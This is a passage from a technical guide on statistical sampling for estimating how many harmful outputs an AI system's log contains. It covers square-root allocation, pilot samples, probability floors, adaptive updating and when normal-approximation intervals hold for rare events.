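| 0.25 | 51 | 791 | 19,158 | 3.6 | 75% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 577 | 2,855 | 16,568 | 36 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 4,201 | 6,608 | 9,191 | 256 | 75% |
| 1 (proportional) | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 724 | 158% |

The number of harmful outputs found rises with each row of the table, while the precision improves and then gets worse. The count is a good guide to precision under uniform sampling, where every harmful output has the same weight, but not here, because the weights differ so much. Proportional sampling finds about 720 harmful outputs in band A and estimates that band's total of 1,200 with a standard error of only 28, whereas a single harmful output from band C would count as 49,500 in the estimate.

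At that point, one more label in band A reduces the variance by about 0.17, and one more in band C reduces it by nearly 5,000. Uniform sampling instead gives band A too few labels, only four on average. A fifth would reduce the variance by about 1.2 million, compared with 50 for an extra label in band C. Under the square-root rule, an extra label reduces the variance by about 72 in any band.

YouTube saw a milder version of the same effect. According to Liu, importance sampling more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the interval by more than 30%. If the violating videos had all carried equal weight, tripling their number would have narrowed it by 42%.

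Uniform and proportional sampling have the same variance, but their errors differ. Two in three uniform samples contain no harmful outputs. A proportional sample almost always contains hundreds, but in 99.6% of audits none of them comes from band C. The estimates from those audits average 1,800 and typically vary by about 310, so they are usually close to the true 2,000. In the other 0.4%, a harmful output from band C raises the estimate above 50,000.

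Most proportional audits of the example log would therefore do well, but only because band C contains few harmful outputs. Suppose it contained 2,000 instead of 200, bringing the log's total to 3,800, and the auditor used the same sampling probabilities as before. In 96% of audits, proportional sampling would still miss all 2,000, and the estimate would again be about 1,800, less than half the true total. The estimated standard errors in those audits would be around 17%, so the auditor would see no sign in the results that the estimate was far too low. With the square-root rule's probabilities, 28% of audits would find at least one harmful output in band C.

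### Why regression studies sample in proportion to p

Some of the statistical literature on rare events does recommend sampling in proportion to p, but for a different task. In *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021) sample records to reduce the computing needed to fit a model that predicts a rare outcome. They apply their method to a month of click data with more than 0.3 trillion records, where every label is already known because the system logged whether each user clicked.

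Wang and colleagues keep every positive record and sample only some of the negatives. The optimal probability for a negative record is proportional to p times a term for the record's influence on the fitted model. If that term is hard to compute, they suggest using p alone, which is not optimal but is still better than sampling the negatives uniformly.

Sampling negatives in proportion to p applies the square-root rule to a different variance. When we fit a model such as a logistic regression, each record affects the result in proportion to y − p, its label minus its prediction. For a negative record, this difference is −p, and its square is p². If we ignore the influence term, the variance from thinning the negatives depends on Σ p²/π, so the best π is proportional to the square root of p², which is p. The positives add no sampling variance because the procedure keeps all of them.

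In a rate audit, by contrast, the variance comes from the harmful outputs, and the auditor cannot keep all of them because the purpose of the audit is to find them. A negative record with a high p is informative for a regression because the model nearly misclassified it, but for a rate estimate it counts the same as any other harmless output.

Whether the labels are known also matters in regression. When all labels are available, the best probabilities in the 2022 comparison by Wang and colleagues are proportional to |y − p| times an influence term, so a positive record to which the model gave a very low probability has a high chance of selection. If the labels are unknown, the average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), and the rule goes back to √(p(1 − p)), which is almost √p for rare outcomes. *Optimal Sampling for Generalized Linear Models under Measurement Constraints* (2019) covers regression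 with expensive labels, where the sampling probabilities can depend on no labels except those of a small pilot sample. Its estimates were about as good as those from methods that use every label.

The two tasks also call for different samples. The method in *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models* (2026), which selects the variables that belong in a regression, is designed to draw small subsamples with a balance of positives and negatives. In the best sample for estimating the example log's rate, only about 36 of the 20,000 outputs are harmful.

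### Pinterest's sampling weights

Pinterest's production system uses a formula with adjustable exponents instead of estimating p. Dobi and colleagues calculate the priority for their reservoir sampling as

w = C^ν (s^γ + ε),

where C is its number of views that day and s is its risk score. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw. The small constant ε keeps every item's priority above zero, and items without a score receive a substitute such as the day's median. In production both exponents are 1, so the priority is essentially views times score. The exponent for views agrees with the square-root rule, because a violating post adds all of its views to the total.

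Dobi and colleagues compared this design with sampling by views alone over a year of daily runs, using the same number of labels. This design's samples had 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times the share of violating content in three policy areas. Typical settings use 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day per area and can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% between one week and the next. By the paper's planning formula, this corresponds to a relative standard error of about 3% to 4% for a single day. The example log would need more than 2.5 million labels for that precision, so violations must be much more common on Pinterest, or its scores much better at finding them. The company keeps the actual rates confidential.

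The higher share of violations does not by itself show that the estimates became more precise. If the scores were true probabilities, an exponent of 1 would be proportional sampling, which finds many violations but is no more precise than sampling by views alone.

Dobi and colleagues measured the effect on precision in a simulation. They created 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations, with view counts that varied enormously. Scores averaged 0.2 for harmless items and 0.8 for violations. For each value of γ, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items and recorded how much the estimates varied.

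Raising γ from 0, where the score is not used, to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, as the share of violations in the sample rose from 0.5% to 1.9%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample consisted of violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 and about 1.6 times as wide as at γ = 0.

Setting γ to 1 or 2 worked better than 0.5, the value the square-root rule would give if the scores were equal to p. These scores are not probabilities, and Liu explains that this is normal for classifiers of rare content. Developers often train them on data with extra violations or fewer harmless items, which changes the scores they produce.

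The score distributions that Dobi and colleagues published make it possible to calculate p in the simulation:

| Score s | Chance of violation p | √p |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.001% | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.071 |
| 0.8 | 72% | 0.849 |

√p rises by a factor of 23 between scores of 0.2 and 0.5, while the score rises by a factor of 2.5. Between 0.5 and 0.8, the factors are 12 and 1.6. An exponent of 1 is therefore a much more cautious choice than the square-root rule, and an exponent of 2 is closer to the rule. An exponent of 1 also gains precision here, because p rises so much faster than s that the design stays far from sampling in proportion to p.

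The failure at an exponent of 4 has another cause. The simulation estimated the total number of views from the sample, as the Hájek estimate does, instead of using the exact total. At a high exponent, harmless items with very low scores have a very small chance of selection and therefore very large weights. When the sample contains one of them, the estimated total jumps. Dobi and colleagues also attribute the problem to a ratio made unstable by a few extreme weights.

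An estimate that divides by the known total avoids this, because harmless items then contribute nothing. With the same score distributions, the variance formula predicts that the interval would be about a third narrower at γ = 2 than at γ = 1, and less than half as wide at γ = 4, the value that failed. The best exponent for the simulated scores would be about 4.

To choose γ for a new policy, Dobi and colleagues recommend trying 0 and 1 for a few days, then raising γ to find more violations as long as the effective sample size stays above a target. Leslie Kish's formula for this size is (Σ w)² / Σ w² over all sampled items, where w is now each item's weight in the estimate. The size falls when a few weights are much larger than the others.

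Since most sampled items are harmless, Kish's effective sample size mainly describes the stability of the estimated total. It is a sensible safeguard when the total has to be estimated from the sample, but a poor guide to precision when the total is known. In the example log, it is 20,000 for uniform sampling and about 2,000 for proportional sampling, although the two designs are equally precise. In a second simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores progressively worse at separating violations from harmless items. The intervals became 27% and then 63% wider, while the effective sample size stayed at 43% of the sample and then rose to 49%.

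The best exponent depends on how steeply p rises with the score, which varies between classifiers and can change when the developer retrains one. An auditor who estimates p at each score level can apply the square-root rule directly instead of searching for an exponent.

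## Running the pilot

To apply the square-root rule, the auditor must first estimate p, the chance that an output with a given score is harmful. Auditors usually do this with a pilot, a small labeled sample taken before the main one, but they can also use labels from an earlier audit. If harm rates have changed since then, using the old labels makes the new audit's estimate of the harm rate less precise but does not bias it.

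In the example, the pilot uses 2,000 labels in addition to the 20,000 in the main sample, so the figures stay comparable with the earlier ones. If the pilot's labels came from those 20,000 instead, the relative standard error under the square-root rule would rise from 60% to 63%.

### What the pilot has to supply

The pilot's main product is a harm rate for each score level. Two other numbers follow from those rates. One is the rule's normalizing constant c, which depends on Σ √p. The other is the planned sample size. For a target standard error of t harmful outputs, solving the variance formula for n gives

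n = (Σ √p)² / (t² + Y).

With three bands, the auditor knows how many outputs each contains and can compute Σ √p by hand. If every output has its own p, computing the sum takes an extra pass over the log. Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) avoid this pass in *Rare-Feature-Adaptive Subsampling for Big Data Regression* by estimating the constant from the pilot, weighting each pilot record by the inverse of its sampling probability. Wang and colleagues adjusted the constant for their click data until the sample had the right size.

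An error in the auditor's figure for Σ √p changes the sample size but does not bias the estimate, provided the program stores the sampling probabilities it used. If the figure is 10% too low, the sample will be about 11% larger than planned.

### Choosing outputs for the pilot

In their simulations, Wang and colleagues drew a pilot of about 100 positive and 100 negative records. They could do this because they already had every label. An auditor would first have to find 100 harmful outputs, which would take about five million labels under uniform sampling.

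Methods for costly labels usually begin with a uniform pilot instead. Wang, Wang and Xiong (2022), in *Unweighted estimation based on optimal sample under measurement constraints*, label a simple random sample and fit a preliminary model to it. They then use that model and each record's known features to compute the sampling probabilities for the main sample, which requires no further labels.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Surrogate-assisted optimal sampling for risk prediction under measurement constraints*, add a group of confirmed cases. Their main example is health records, where a diagnosis confirms that a patient is ill but some undiagnosed patients are ill too. They keep every diagnosed patient, review a pilot sample of the others drawn with equal probability, and use the results to set unequal sampling probabilities for a second round. Similarly, an auditor could count each output that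 earlier reviewers had confirmed as harmful once, and sample only from the rest of the log.

An auditor learns almost nothing from a uniform pilot when harm is very rare. In the example log, 2,000 uniformly sampled outputs would include no harmful ones 96% of the time. Dong and colleagues measured a similar problem in simulated data sets of 250,000 records, with two yes-or-no features that were each present in 0.1% of records. A uniform pilot of 300 records was inadequate for estimating the effect of at least one feature in 87.8% of runs. A pilot of 1,000 records was still inadequate in 58.6% of runs.

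They solve this with a "balanced" pilot, which favours records with rare features and had no such failures in the same runs. For a single yes-or-no feature, on average half the sample comes from records with the feature and half from records without it. If the feature were membership of band A, each output in that band would be 4,999 times as likely to enter the pilot as an output outside it.

The balanced design works without labels because the features are known in advance. The auditor knows each output's screening score before checking the output for harm, and so can take a fixed number of pilot outputs from each score band.

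### A pilot of 2,000 labels

Suppose the auditor labels 1,000 random outputs from band A and 1,000 from band B. The sample from band A should contain about 60 harmful outputs, give or take seven, so the estimated rate will typically be within 12% of the true rate. The sampling probability depends on the square root of the rate, so it will typically be within about 6% of the value the true rate would give.

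The sample from band B should contain 0.6 harmful outputs on average, and there is a 54% chance that it contains none. The next table shows what the auditor would conclude from each likely result, assuming the estimate for band A is exactly right and the auditor sets band C's rate to zero.

| Harmful outputs in band B's pilot | Probability | Estimated total for band B | Labels planned for a 10% error |
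|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 54% | 0 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 33% | 980 | 26,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1,960 | 23,000 |

The true requirement for a 10% error is about 690,000 labels. All three plans fall far short, mainly because they ignore band C.

If the pilot found no harmful outputs in band B and the auditor estimated the band's rate as zero, the square-root rule would also exclude that band from the main sample. The auditor can avoid this by adding 0.5 to the count, so that counts of 0, 1 and 2 give estimated rates of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 per 1,000. With the correct rates for the other bands, the main sample would then have a relative standard error of 60%, 61% or 62%. Knowing band B's rate exactly would give 60%, so a larger pilot there would hardly improve the allocation.

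No pilot of practical size can measure the rate of harmful outputs in band C. Finding one there takes about 495,000 labels on average, and an auditor who used all 20,000 main labels on the band would still have a 96% chance of finding none. Adding half a harmful output to the count does not help much. If the auditor labeled 1,000 outputs from band C and found none harmful, the adjusted rate would be 0.0005, about 250 times the true rate. The main sample would then be close to uniform, and its estimate would have a relative standard error of 103%.

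The auditor therefore has to assume a rate for band C, perhaps by extending the downward trend from band A to band B. The assumed rate can be quite wrong without making the allocation much worse. A guess that is 10 times too high or too low raises the relative standard error from 60% to 66%, and one that is 100 times too high or too low raises it to 88%. But a guess of zero would exclude the band from the sample and bias the estimate.

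The planned sample size depends heavily on the assumed rate. For a 10% error, the formula gives about 155,000 labels if that rate is 10 times too low and about 1.5 million if it is 10 times too high. An auditor should therefore report the required budget as a range.

### The probability floor

A probability floor protects the estimate from a pilot that puts some part of the log at or near zero. The simplest way to create one is to mix the pilot's design with uniform sampling. Let π′ be the sampling probabilities that the pilot suggests, which add up to n, and let α be the share of the budget that goes to the uniform part. Each output then has the sampling probability

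π = (1 − α)π′ + α n/N.

These probabilities still add up to n, so the floor does not change the expected sample size. Every output has a probability of at least αn/N, which is one in 50,000 for α = 10% and one in 10,000 for α = 50%.

The mixture also limits how much harm a bad pilot can do. Since π is at least as large as each of its two parts,

Σ y/π ≤ NY/(αn)  and  Σ y/π ≤ (Σ y/π′)/(1 − α).

The first inequality implies that the variance is at most about 1/α times that of uniform sampling, however bad the pilot is. The second implies that it is at most about 1/(1 − α) times that of the pilot's own design. With α = 50%, the standard error is therefore at most about 41% larger than that of the better of the two designs.

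The table shows the relative standard error for the example log when all the pilot's rates are right, and when its rates for bands A and B are right but its rate for band C is zero.

| Uniform share α | All rates right | Band C put at zero |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 60% | band C never sampled |
| 2% | 60% | 354% |
| 10% | 60% | 158% |
| 25% | 60% | 101% |
| 50% | 62% | 72% |
| 75% | 69% | 61% |
| 100% | 158% | 158% |

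With a 10% share, the mixture is no more precise than uniform sampling. Each harmful output in band C has a weight of 50,000, ten times its weight under uniform sampling, but the band contains only a tenth of all harmful outputs, so the two effects cancel. As with proportional sampling, 99.6% of audits include no harmful outputs from band C, so the typical audit looks more precise than it is.

Giving half the budget to the uniform part is worthwhile in this log. It adds two percentage points of error if the pilot is right and avoids most of the damage if the pilot is wrong. Half is a much larger share than is common in regression. Dong and colleagues set this share, α, to 2% in their simulations, where its purpose was to stop errors in the pilot from creating a few extreme weights. In a rate audit, the uniform part may be the only source of labels in the lowest band, and it also determines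 how tight an upper limit the auditor can put on harm there.

Wang and colleagues use a different kind of floor, raising every sampling probability below a chosen minimum to that minimum. Their theorem that the weighted estimate is approximately normal in large samples requires the minimum to stay above a fixed fraction of the average sampling rate. For their click data, they chose the minimum by cross-validation, trying values from one in a million up to the value that made sampling uniform. Moderate values predicted clicks best. An auditor would need many known harmful outputs from band C to choose the minimum this way.

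### Using the pilot's labels in the estimate

The pilot determines the sampling probabilities of the main sample, but this does not bias the main estimate. Once the pilot is complete, those probabilities are fixed numbers. If the program then makes a fresh random draw for every output in the log, including those already in the pilot, the proof for the Horvitz-Thompson estimate applies as before:

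E(Ŷ | pilot) = Y.

This holds for every pilot, good or bad, as long as no sampling probability is zero, so it also holds on average over all pilots.

An auditor estimating a rate doesn't need the extra conditions that regression papers place on the pilot, because the log is fixed and only the draws are random. Wang, Wang and Xiong either require the pilot to be much smaller than the square root of the number of records or remove its records before drawing the main sample. *More Efficient Estimation for Logistic Regression with Optimal Subsample* (Wang, 2018) likewise assumes a pilot that is either very small or independent of the data. These papers treat the records themselves as a random sample from a wider population, so the pilot and the main sample share some of the same chance variation.

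The main estimate is valid without the pilot's labels, but discarding them wastes information. One option is to remove the pilot's outputs from the log, count the harmful ones exactly, and estimate the total for the rest. This is unbiased, but it reduces the variance by less than 0.2% in the example because each harmful output in the pilot counts only once and isn't weighted to represent other outputs.

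A better option is to make a separate weighted estimate from the pilot and average it with the main one. For each band that the pilot covers, the auditor chooses a fraction λ and computes

λŶ₁ + (1 − λ)Ŷ₂,

where Ŷ₁ is the pilot's estimate of the band's total and Ŷ₂ is the main sample's. If V₁ and V₂ are their variances, the average has variance λ²V₁ + (1 − λ)²V₂. There is no covariance term, because the main estimate has an expected error of zero whatever the pilot found.

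The pilot has more labels than the main sample in band A (1,000 against 577) but fewer in band B (1,000 against 2,855). Reasonable values of λ are therefore 0.6 for band A and 0.25 for band B.

| Band | Variance, main sample only | Variance, average |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 40,400 | 14,700 |
| B | 205,300 | 152,200 |
| C | 1,194,900 | 1,194,900 |
| Relative standard error for the log | 60% | 58% |

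The gain is small because the pilot contains nothing from band C. The auditor must choose λ before seeing the pilot's labels, or the average can be biased. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its estimated variance would be especially bad, because a pilot with no harmful outputs in band B has an estimated variance of zero and would receive all the weight.

Dong and colleagues propose combining the two samples into one. An output enters the combined sample if either draw selects it, and it enters only once. If the two sampling probabilities are π₁ and π₂, the probability of entering at least once is

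π₁ + (1 − π₁)π₂,

and the inverse of this is the output's weight. When both sets of probabilities are fixed in advance, this union estimate is exactly unbiased. It is also slightly more precise than the average, with variances of about 14,300 in band A and 152,000 in band B.

But when π₂ depends on the pilot's results, the formula no longer gives the true probability of selection. A harmful output found in band B's pilot raises π₂ for the whole band, which lowers the weight of that output, so the harmful outputs in the pilot count for too little. Suppose the auditor adds half a harmful output to band B's count, as before, and has the correct rates for the other bands. The union estimate for band B then averages about 566 instead of 600, about 6% too low.

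Dong and colleagues prove that this problem disappears in large samples, but under conditions that the example log is far from meeting. One condition is that the main sampling rate, multiplied by the square root of the pilot's size, grows without limit, and here that product is about 0.009. Even so, a bias of 34 harmful outputs is small compared with a standard error of nearly 1,200.

In their own simulations, Dong and colleagues found that the union estimate had the smallest error and that its estimated error was close to the true one. Two older methods, one that pools the samples without adjusting for overlap and one that averages the two regression estimates, were more accurate than the main sample alone, but their formulas substantially understated the remaining error. Dong and colleagues attribute the understatement to records that appear in both samples.

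That warning concerns two regression estimates whose errors are correlated even when the draws are independent, because both depend on the same randomly generated records. It does not apply to the average described above. With a fixed log and a fresh draw for the main sample, the errors are uncorrelated, and an output selected twice can safely count in both estimates. The average is therefore the simpler choice for a rate audit, and it loses almost no precision.

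### Experiments with misleading pilots

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the pilot is wrong. They simulated data sets of 500,000 records with about 400 negatives for every positive, used a pilot to choose subsamples, and fitted a logistic regression to those subsamples. They distorted the pilot either by shifting its intercept or by adding random noise to its coefficients.

Shifting the intercept did not change which methods did best, even when the shift multiplied the predicted odds by as much as 400. Such a shift multiplies all the small predicted chances by roughly the same factor, which normalization cancels. A common factor also cancels under the square-root rule. If a pilot overestimates every harm rate by a factor of two, the sampling probabilities stay the same, but the planned number of labels for a given relative error falls by half.

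Noise in the coefficients harmed the estimate much more, because it changed which records looked likely to be positive. The true coefficients were all 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.5 or 1. At the highest noise level, the weighted estimate could be worse than an estimate from uniformly sampled negatives.

An alternative estimate based on the likelihood performed better, though it could also do worse than uniform sampling when the noise was large. It uses the logarithm of the sampling probability instead of its inverse, so a very small probability has less influence. However, it relies on a correct model of how the outcome depends on the features. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate needs no such model, but a bad pilot reduces its precision more.

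Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use some early labels to choose how far to move towards uniform sampling. Their method extends the active inference of Zrnic and Candès, which samples more heavily where a model's predictions seem uncertain. They use the labels to estimate how large the prediction errors are in different parts of the data. They then compute the variance for a range of mixtures of the active and uniform designs, and choose the mixture with the smallest worst-case variance if those estimates are wrong by up to a set amount.

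In a small constructed example with 7,000 points and a budget of 1,400 labels, the error estimates were too low in the hard region and too high in the easy ones. Active sampling was only as precise as uniform sampling with 1,213 labels, so it was worse than uniform sampling with the full budget. The robust method did better than both, matching the precision of uniform sampling with 1,491 labels.

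Li and colleagues repeated the test on the Pew survey, running 500 trials for each setting and counting the early labels towards the budget. Active sampling had a much higher variance than uniform sampling when there were few early labels, but a lower variance when there were many. The robust method was never worse than either. The results were similar for census data and for three sets of texts, where the sampling probabilities came from GPT-4o's stated confidence in its own labels.

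These tests involve outcomes common enough to appear in a few hundred labels. In band C, the early labels would almost certainly all be harmless, and the estimated error would be close to zero. Li and colleagues set the allowance by cross-validation, which would not increase it in this case.

An auditor can still use the worst-case approach by assuming a maximum number of harmful outputs in band C. If the pilot finds none in that band, the best share of the budget for uniform sampling is about 60% for an assumed maximum of 20, 84% for 200, and 95% for 2,000.

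The type of mixture matters too. The formula for the probability floor above is what Li and colleagues call the linear path. They recommend a geometric path instead, in which π is proportional to

(π′)^(1−ρ) (n/N)^ρ,

where ρ runs from 0 for the active design to 1 for uniform sampling. This did best on the Pew survey, but it provides no floor for an output with π′ = 0, because the product is still zero for any ρ below 1. If the pilot design follows the square-root rule, moving halfway along this path makes π proportional to p to the power 0.25, which had a relative standard error of 75% in the earlier comparison of powers. The linear mixture is safer for rare harm.

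### Updating the probabilities as labels arrive

The auditor can revise the sampling probabilities throughout the audit instead of relying on one pilot. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) do this with adaptive importance sampling in *Needle in a Haystack*. They draw a small batch of items, label it, update a model of how likely each item is to be positive, and use it to choose the next batch. Each label keeps the weight that applied when its item was drawn.

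For a rate, this stays unbiased because each new weighted draw is right on average given everything learned so far, as with the main estimate after a pilot. Marchant and Rubinstein also prove that their estimates approach a normal distribution as labels accumulate, provided the weights do not become too extreme and the variance stabilizes. An auditor could apply this to Poisson sampling by splitting the budget into four waves of 5,000 labels and averaging the four estimates with weights fixed in advance.

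Marchant and Rubinstein tested their method on seven data sets, from matching product listings to detecting credit card fraud. They estimated a classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of true cases it catches. After 2,000 labels and over 1,000 repetitions, their method had the lowest average squared error, or tied for it, on six of the seven. On a product-matching set with about 1,075 negatives for every positive, uniform and stratified sampling had squared errors at least ten times as large as those of the methods that favoured likely positives. But when the initial scores were accurate, updating them helped little.

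Their most extreme data set contained about 200 positives among 676,000 items, whereas band C contains the same number of harmful outputs among 99 million. Under the square-root rule, about 4,100 of the first 5,000 outputs labeled would come from band C, with a 0.8% chance that any of those were harmful. In nearly every audit, updating would therefore only lower the band's estimated rate and its sampling probabilities. Any harmful output found later would then have an even larger weight, so the auditor should keep the same floor in every wave.

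Marchant and Rubinstein give two versions of the update rule, one for labels that can vary between reviews of the same item and one for labels that never vary. When estimating a rate, the first makes the sampling probability proportional to √p and the second makes it proportional to p. The second is optimal in the long run, when the model has learned which items are positive and every p is close to 0 or 1. An audit that labels one output in 5,000 never reaches that point, and sampling in proportion to p would be no more precise there than uniform sampling. The auditor should therefore use the square-root version even if reviewers always agree.

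## When the normal approximation holds

Auditors usually report an estimate with an interval around it. The standard interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. The sample worked by hand earlier gave an estimate of 1,820 and a standard error of 537, so its interval runs from about 770 to 2,870 harmful outputs.

The "95%" on such an interval means that if many auditors sampled the same log with the same sampling probabilities, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true total. This works if the estimates are spread around the true total in roughly a normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, and if the estimated standard error is close to the true one. Asymptotic normality is the result that the distribution of the estimates approaches a normal curve as some quantity grows, but for rare harm that quantity is not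 the size of the log.

An estimate with the correct variance may still not be normally distributed. *Low-Order Inclusion Probabilities Do Not Determine Asymptotic Normality* (Chen, 2026) compares ordinary random sampling with a design that picks one of N prearranged groups. The units are points in a geometry where every pair of points lies on exactly one line, and the groups are the lines. Any two units are therefore as likely to be sampled together as under ordinary sampling, so the estimates have the same mean and variance under both designs. Yet as the population grows, the distribution of the estimate approaches a normal curve under ordinary sampling and an exponential curve, which has a long tail on one side, under the grouped design.

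Poisson sampling avoids this problem because its draws are independent. The total must still consist of many contributions, none of which dominates, a requirement Chen includes in describing the central limit theorem.

### The condition for a weighted count

Let W = 1/π be the weight of a harmful output. The error of the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is a sum over the harmful outputs in the log:

Ŷ − Y = Σ (I/π − 1).

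Each term equals W − 1 if the program selects the output and −1 if it does not. The terms are independent, with mean zero and variance W − 1. Their variances add up to V, the variance of the estimate.

Lindeberg's version of the central limit theorem covers independent terms of unequal size. It says that the sum approaches a normal curve if unusually large terms contribute a vanishing share of the variance. For a weighted harmful count, this means that for every fixed ε > 0,

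(1/V) Σ (W − 1) → 0, summing only over harmful outputs with W > ε√V.

The simplest way to meet this condition is to keep the largest weight small compared with the standard error √V, because the sum then has no terms. If one weight is as large as the standard error, a single draw can move the estimate as much as all the draws together typically do.

A few larger weights don't invalidate the normal approximation if they add little variance. In an audit with a standard error of 1,000, one harmful output with a weight of 10,000 contributes only 1% of the variance and appears in one sample in 10,000.

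When every output has the same sampling probability, V = Y(1 − π)/π, and the comparison simplifies to

W²/V = 1 / (πY(1 − π)).

For small π this is 1/(πY), where πY is the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample. The curve becomes normal only as πY grows. The size of the log does not appear in the formula. If the example log were ten times as large with the same rate, it would contain 20,000 harmful outputs, but each would be a tenth as likely to be among the 20,000 outputs sampled uniformly for labeling, so the expected number found would still be 0.4.

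The table shows how often the standard interval contains the true total when all weights are equal and large.

| Expected harmful outputs in the sample | Intervals containing the true total |
|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 30 | 93% |
| 100 | 94% |

The top row is the uniform audit of the example log. Two in three such audits find no harmful outputs, so their interval runs from zero to zero. Coverage does not rise steadily with the expected count between the rows, because counts are whole numbers. For instance, it is 94% at an expected count of 2.8 but 80% at 3. The misses are also uneven, with about 5.4% of intervals entirely below the true value and 1.5% entirely above it at an expected count of 30.

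*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) also finds that the normal interval for a tiny probability can contain the true value less often than its stated confidence level, and compares several alternatives.

### Theorems for rare events

Research on regression with rare outcomes has reached the same conclusion about what has to grow. Wang and colleagues, in their work on click data, fit a model to all N records, of which N₁ are positive. Let θ̂ be the fitted coefficients and θ* the true ones. They prove that

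√N₁ (θ̂ − θ*) → a normal distribution with a fixed variance.

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N₁, where N₁ is the number of positive records, even though the model also uses every negative record. In the usual theorem, the rate is 1/√N.

They checked this by simulating 100 data sets at each of four sizes, making positives rarer as the data grew. The results for a correctly specified model were:

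| Records N | Average positives N₁ | Variance | N₁ × variance | N × variance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.169 | 5.4 | 169 |
| 10,000 | 64 | 0.097 | 6.2 | 969 |
| 100,000 | 128 | 0.045 | 5.8 | 4,497 |
| 1,000,000 | 256 | 0.018 | 4.6 | 18,048 |

Precision depends mainly on the number of positives, N₁, and not on the total number of records. The variance multiplied by N₁ stays between 4.6 and 6.2, while the variance multiplied by the number of records (last column) rises more than a hundredfold. A thousand times as many records, with eight times as many positives, reduced the variance by a factor of about nine. When the researchers fitted a misspecified model, N₁ times the variance fell from 31 to 12, so the variance was only very roughly proportional to 1/N₁ in that case.

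Discarding some of the negatives does not change this rate if enough of them remain. *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models* proves a similar theorem for weighted regression. The variance has one part from the full data and another proportional to c, which measures the ratio of positives to negatives in the sample. If negatives greatly outnumber positives there, c is close to zero and sampling barely reduces precision. If the sample has far too few negatives, the estimate is still approximately normal, but the scarcer group limits its precision. The precision then depends on ρN, where ρ is the baseline sampling rate for negatives.

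Both theorems assume that the researcher keeps every positive record, which an auditor who has to buy labels cannot do. The audit's precision depends on the harmful outputs that enter the sample, so it would be a mistake to set N₁ to the example log's 2,000 harmful outputs and expect a relative error of about 2%.

Dong and colleagues come closer to this situation because their samples can miss the rare records. The rare records in their regressions are those with an uncommon feature. Let ρ now be the share of records with the feature, and ω their average sampling probability. The error in the feature's estimated effect shrinks in proportion to

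1/√(Nρω),

where Nρω is the expected number of such records in the sample. Their proof of normality requires Nhρ to grow without limit, where h = n/N is the overall sampling rate. This product is what a uniform sample of the same size would be expected to find. With harm in place of the feature, it is 0.4 for the example log, however the auditor allocates the 20,000 labels.

They also give a lower bound on the probability that the sample contains no record with the feature:

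exp(−Nρω / (1 − ζ)),

where ζ is an upper limit on the sampling probabilities. Suppose 100 of 100,000 records have the feature and the researcher samples 1,000 uniformly. The expected number found is 1, and the bound is e^(−1/0.99) ≈ 0.36. At least 36% of samples therefore contain no record with the feature and cannot provide an estimate of its effect. With ten times as many records but the same share and sample size, the bound would hardly change.

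Several assumptions behind these regression theorems are unnecessary for estimating a rate. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate needs no model. It also needs no conditions limiting extreme feature values, because the values it weights and sums are labels of 0 or 1.

Wang and colleagues also assume that positives are rare whatever a record's features are. Their example is car crashes, which are unlikely even among drivers who are on the phone. They contrast this with COVID-19 infection, which was rare overall but common among people living with an infected relative. A rate audit can handle both kinds of case.

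Independent draws and a lower limit on the sampling probabilities do carry over. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, state a theorem for labels that the researcher has to buy. It says that the Horvitz-Thompson estimate under Poisson sampling becomes normal as the data grow if every π stays between γ and 1 − γ for some fixed γ above zero, and if the quantity

(1/N) Σ y²(1 − π)/π

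stays above a fixed positive number. For a harm audit this quantity is at most the rate divided by γ. If the rate falls towards zero as the log grows, the quantity does too, and the theorem no longer applies.

When the rate is fixed, the theorem covers the case where the log and the labeling budget grow together. Suppose the example log were 1,000 times as large and the auditor bought 20 million labels with the same sampling probabilities. The sample would contain about 33 harmful outputs from band C on average, and the largest weight would be 16% of the standard error. At the log's actual size, the largest weight is five times the standard error.

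Fixing the sample size does not solve this. Skalnes and Oberst prove normality under similar conditions for conditional Poisson sampling, which in effect repeats the Poisson draw until the sample has exactly the planned size. In large samples, its variance is never higher than that of ordinary Poisson sampling, but by their formula it would lower the example log's variance of 1.44 million by only about 190.

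They also tested the method on simulated and real data with 100 to 1,000 labels. Their nominal 90% intervals contained the true value between 86% and 90% of the time, with the lowest coverage on the protein data used by Zrnic and Candès. None of these tests involved an outcome nearly as rare as harm in the example log.

### Testing the example log

Under the square-root allocation of 20,000 labels, the standard error is about 1,200 harmful outputs.

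| Band | Weight | Weight / standard error | Expected harmful outputs found | Share of variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 35 | 0.03 | 34.6 | 3% |
| B | 343 | 0.29 | 1.7 | 14% |
| C | 5,975 | 5.0 | 0.03 | 83% |

Lindeberg's condition requires the share of variance from very large weights to be close to zero, but here it is 83%, all of it from band C. If the weights were equal, the expected total of 36 harmful outputs would be enough for a fairly reliable interval.

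The effective event count corrects the raw count for unequal weights. It is the squared total divided by the variance:

Y²/V = 2,000² / 1,440,600 ≈ 2.8.

The estimate is as precise as one based on 2.8 harmful outputs of equal weight, and 1/√2.8 gives the relative standard error of 60%.

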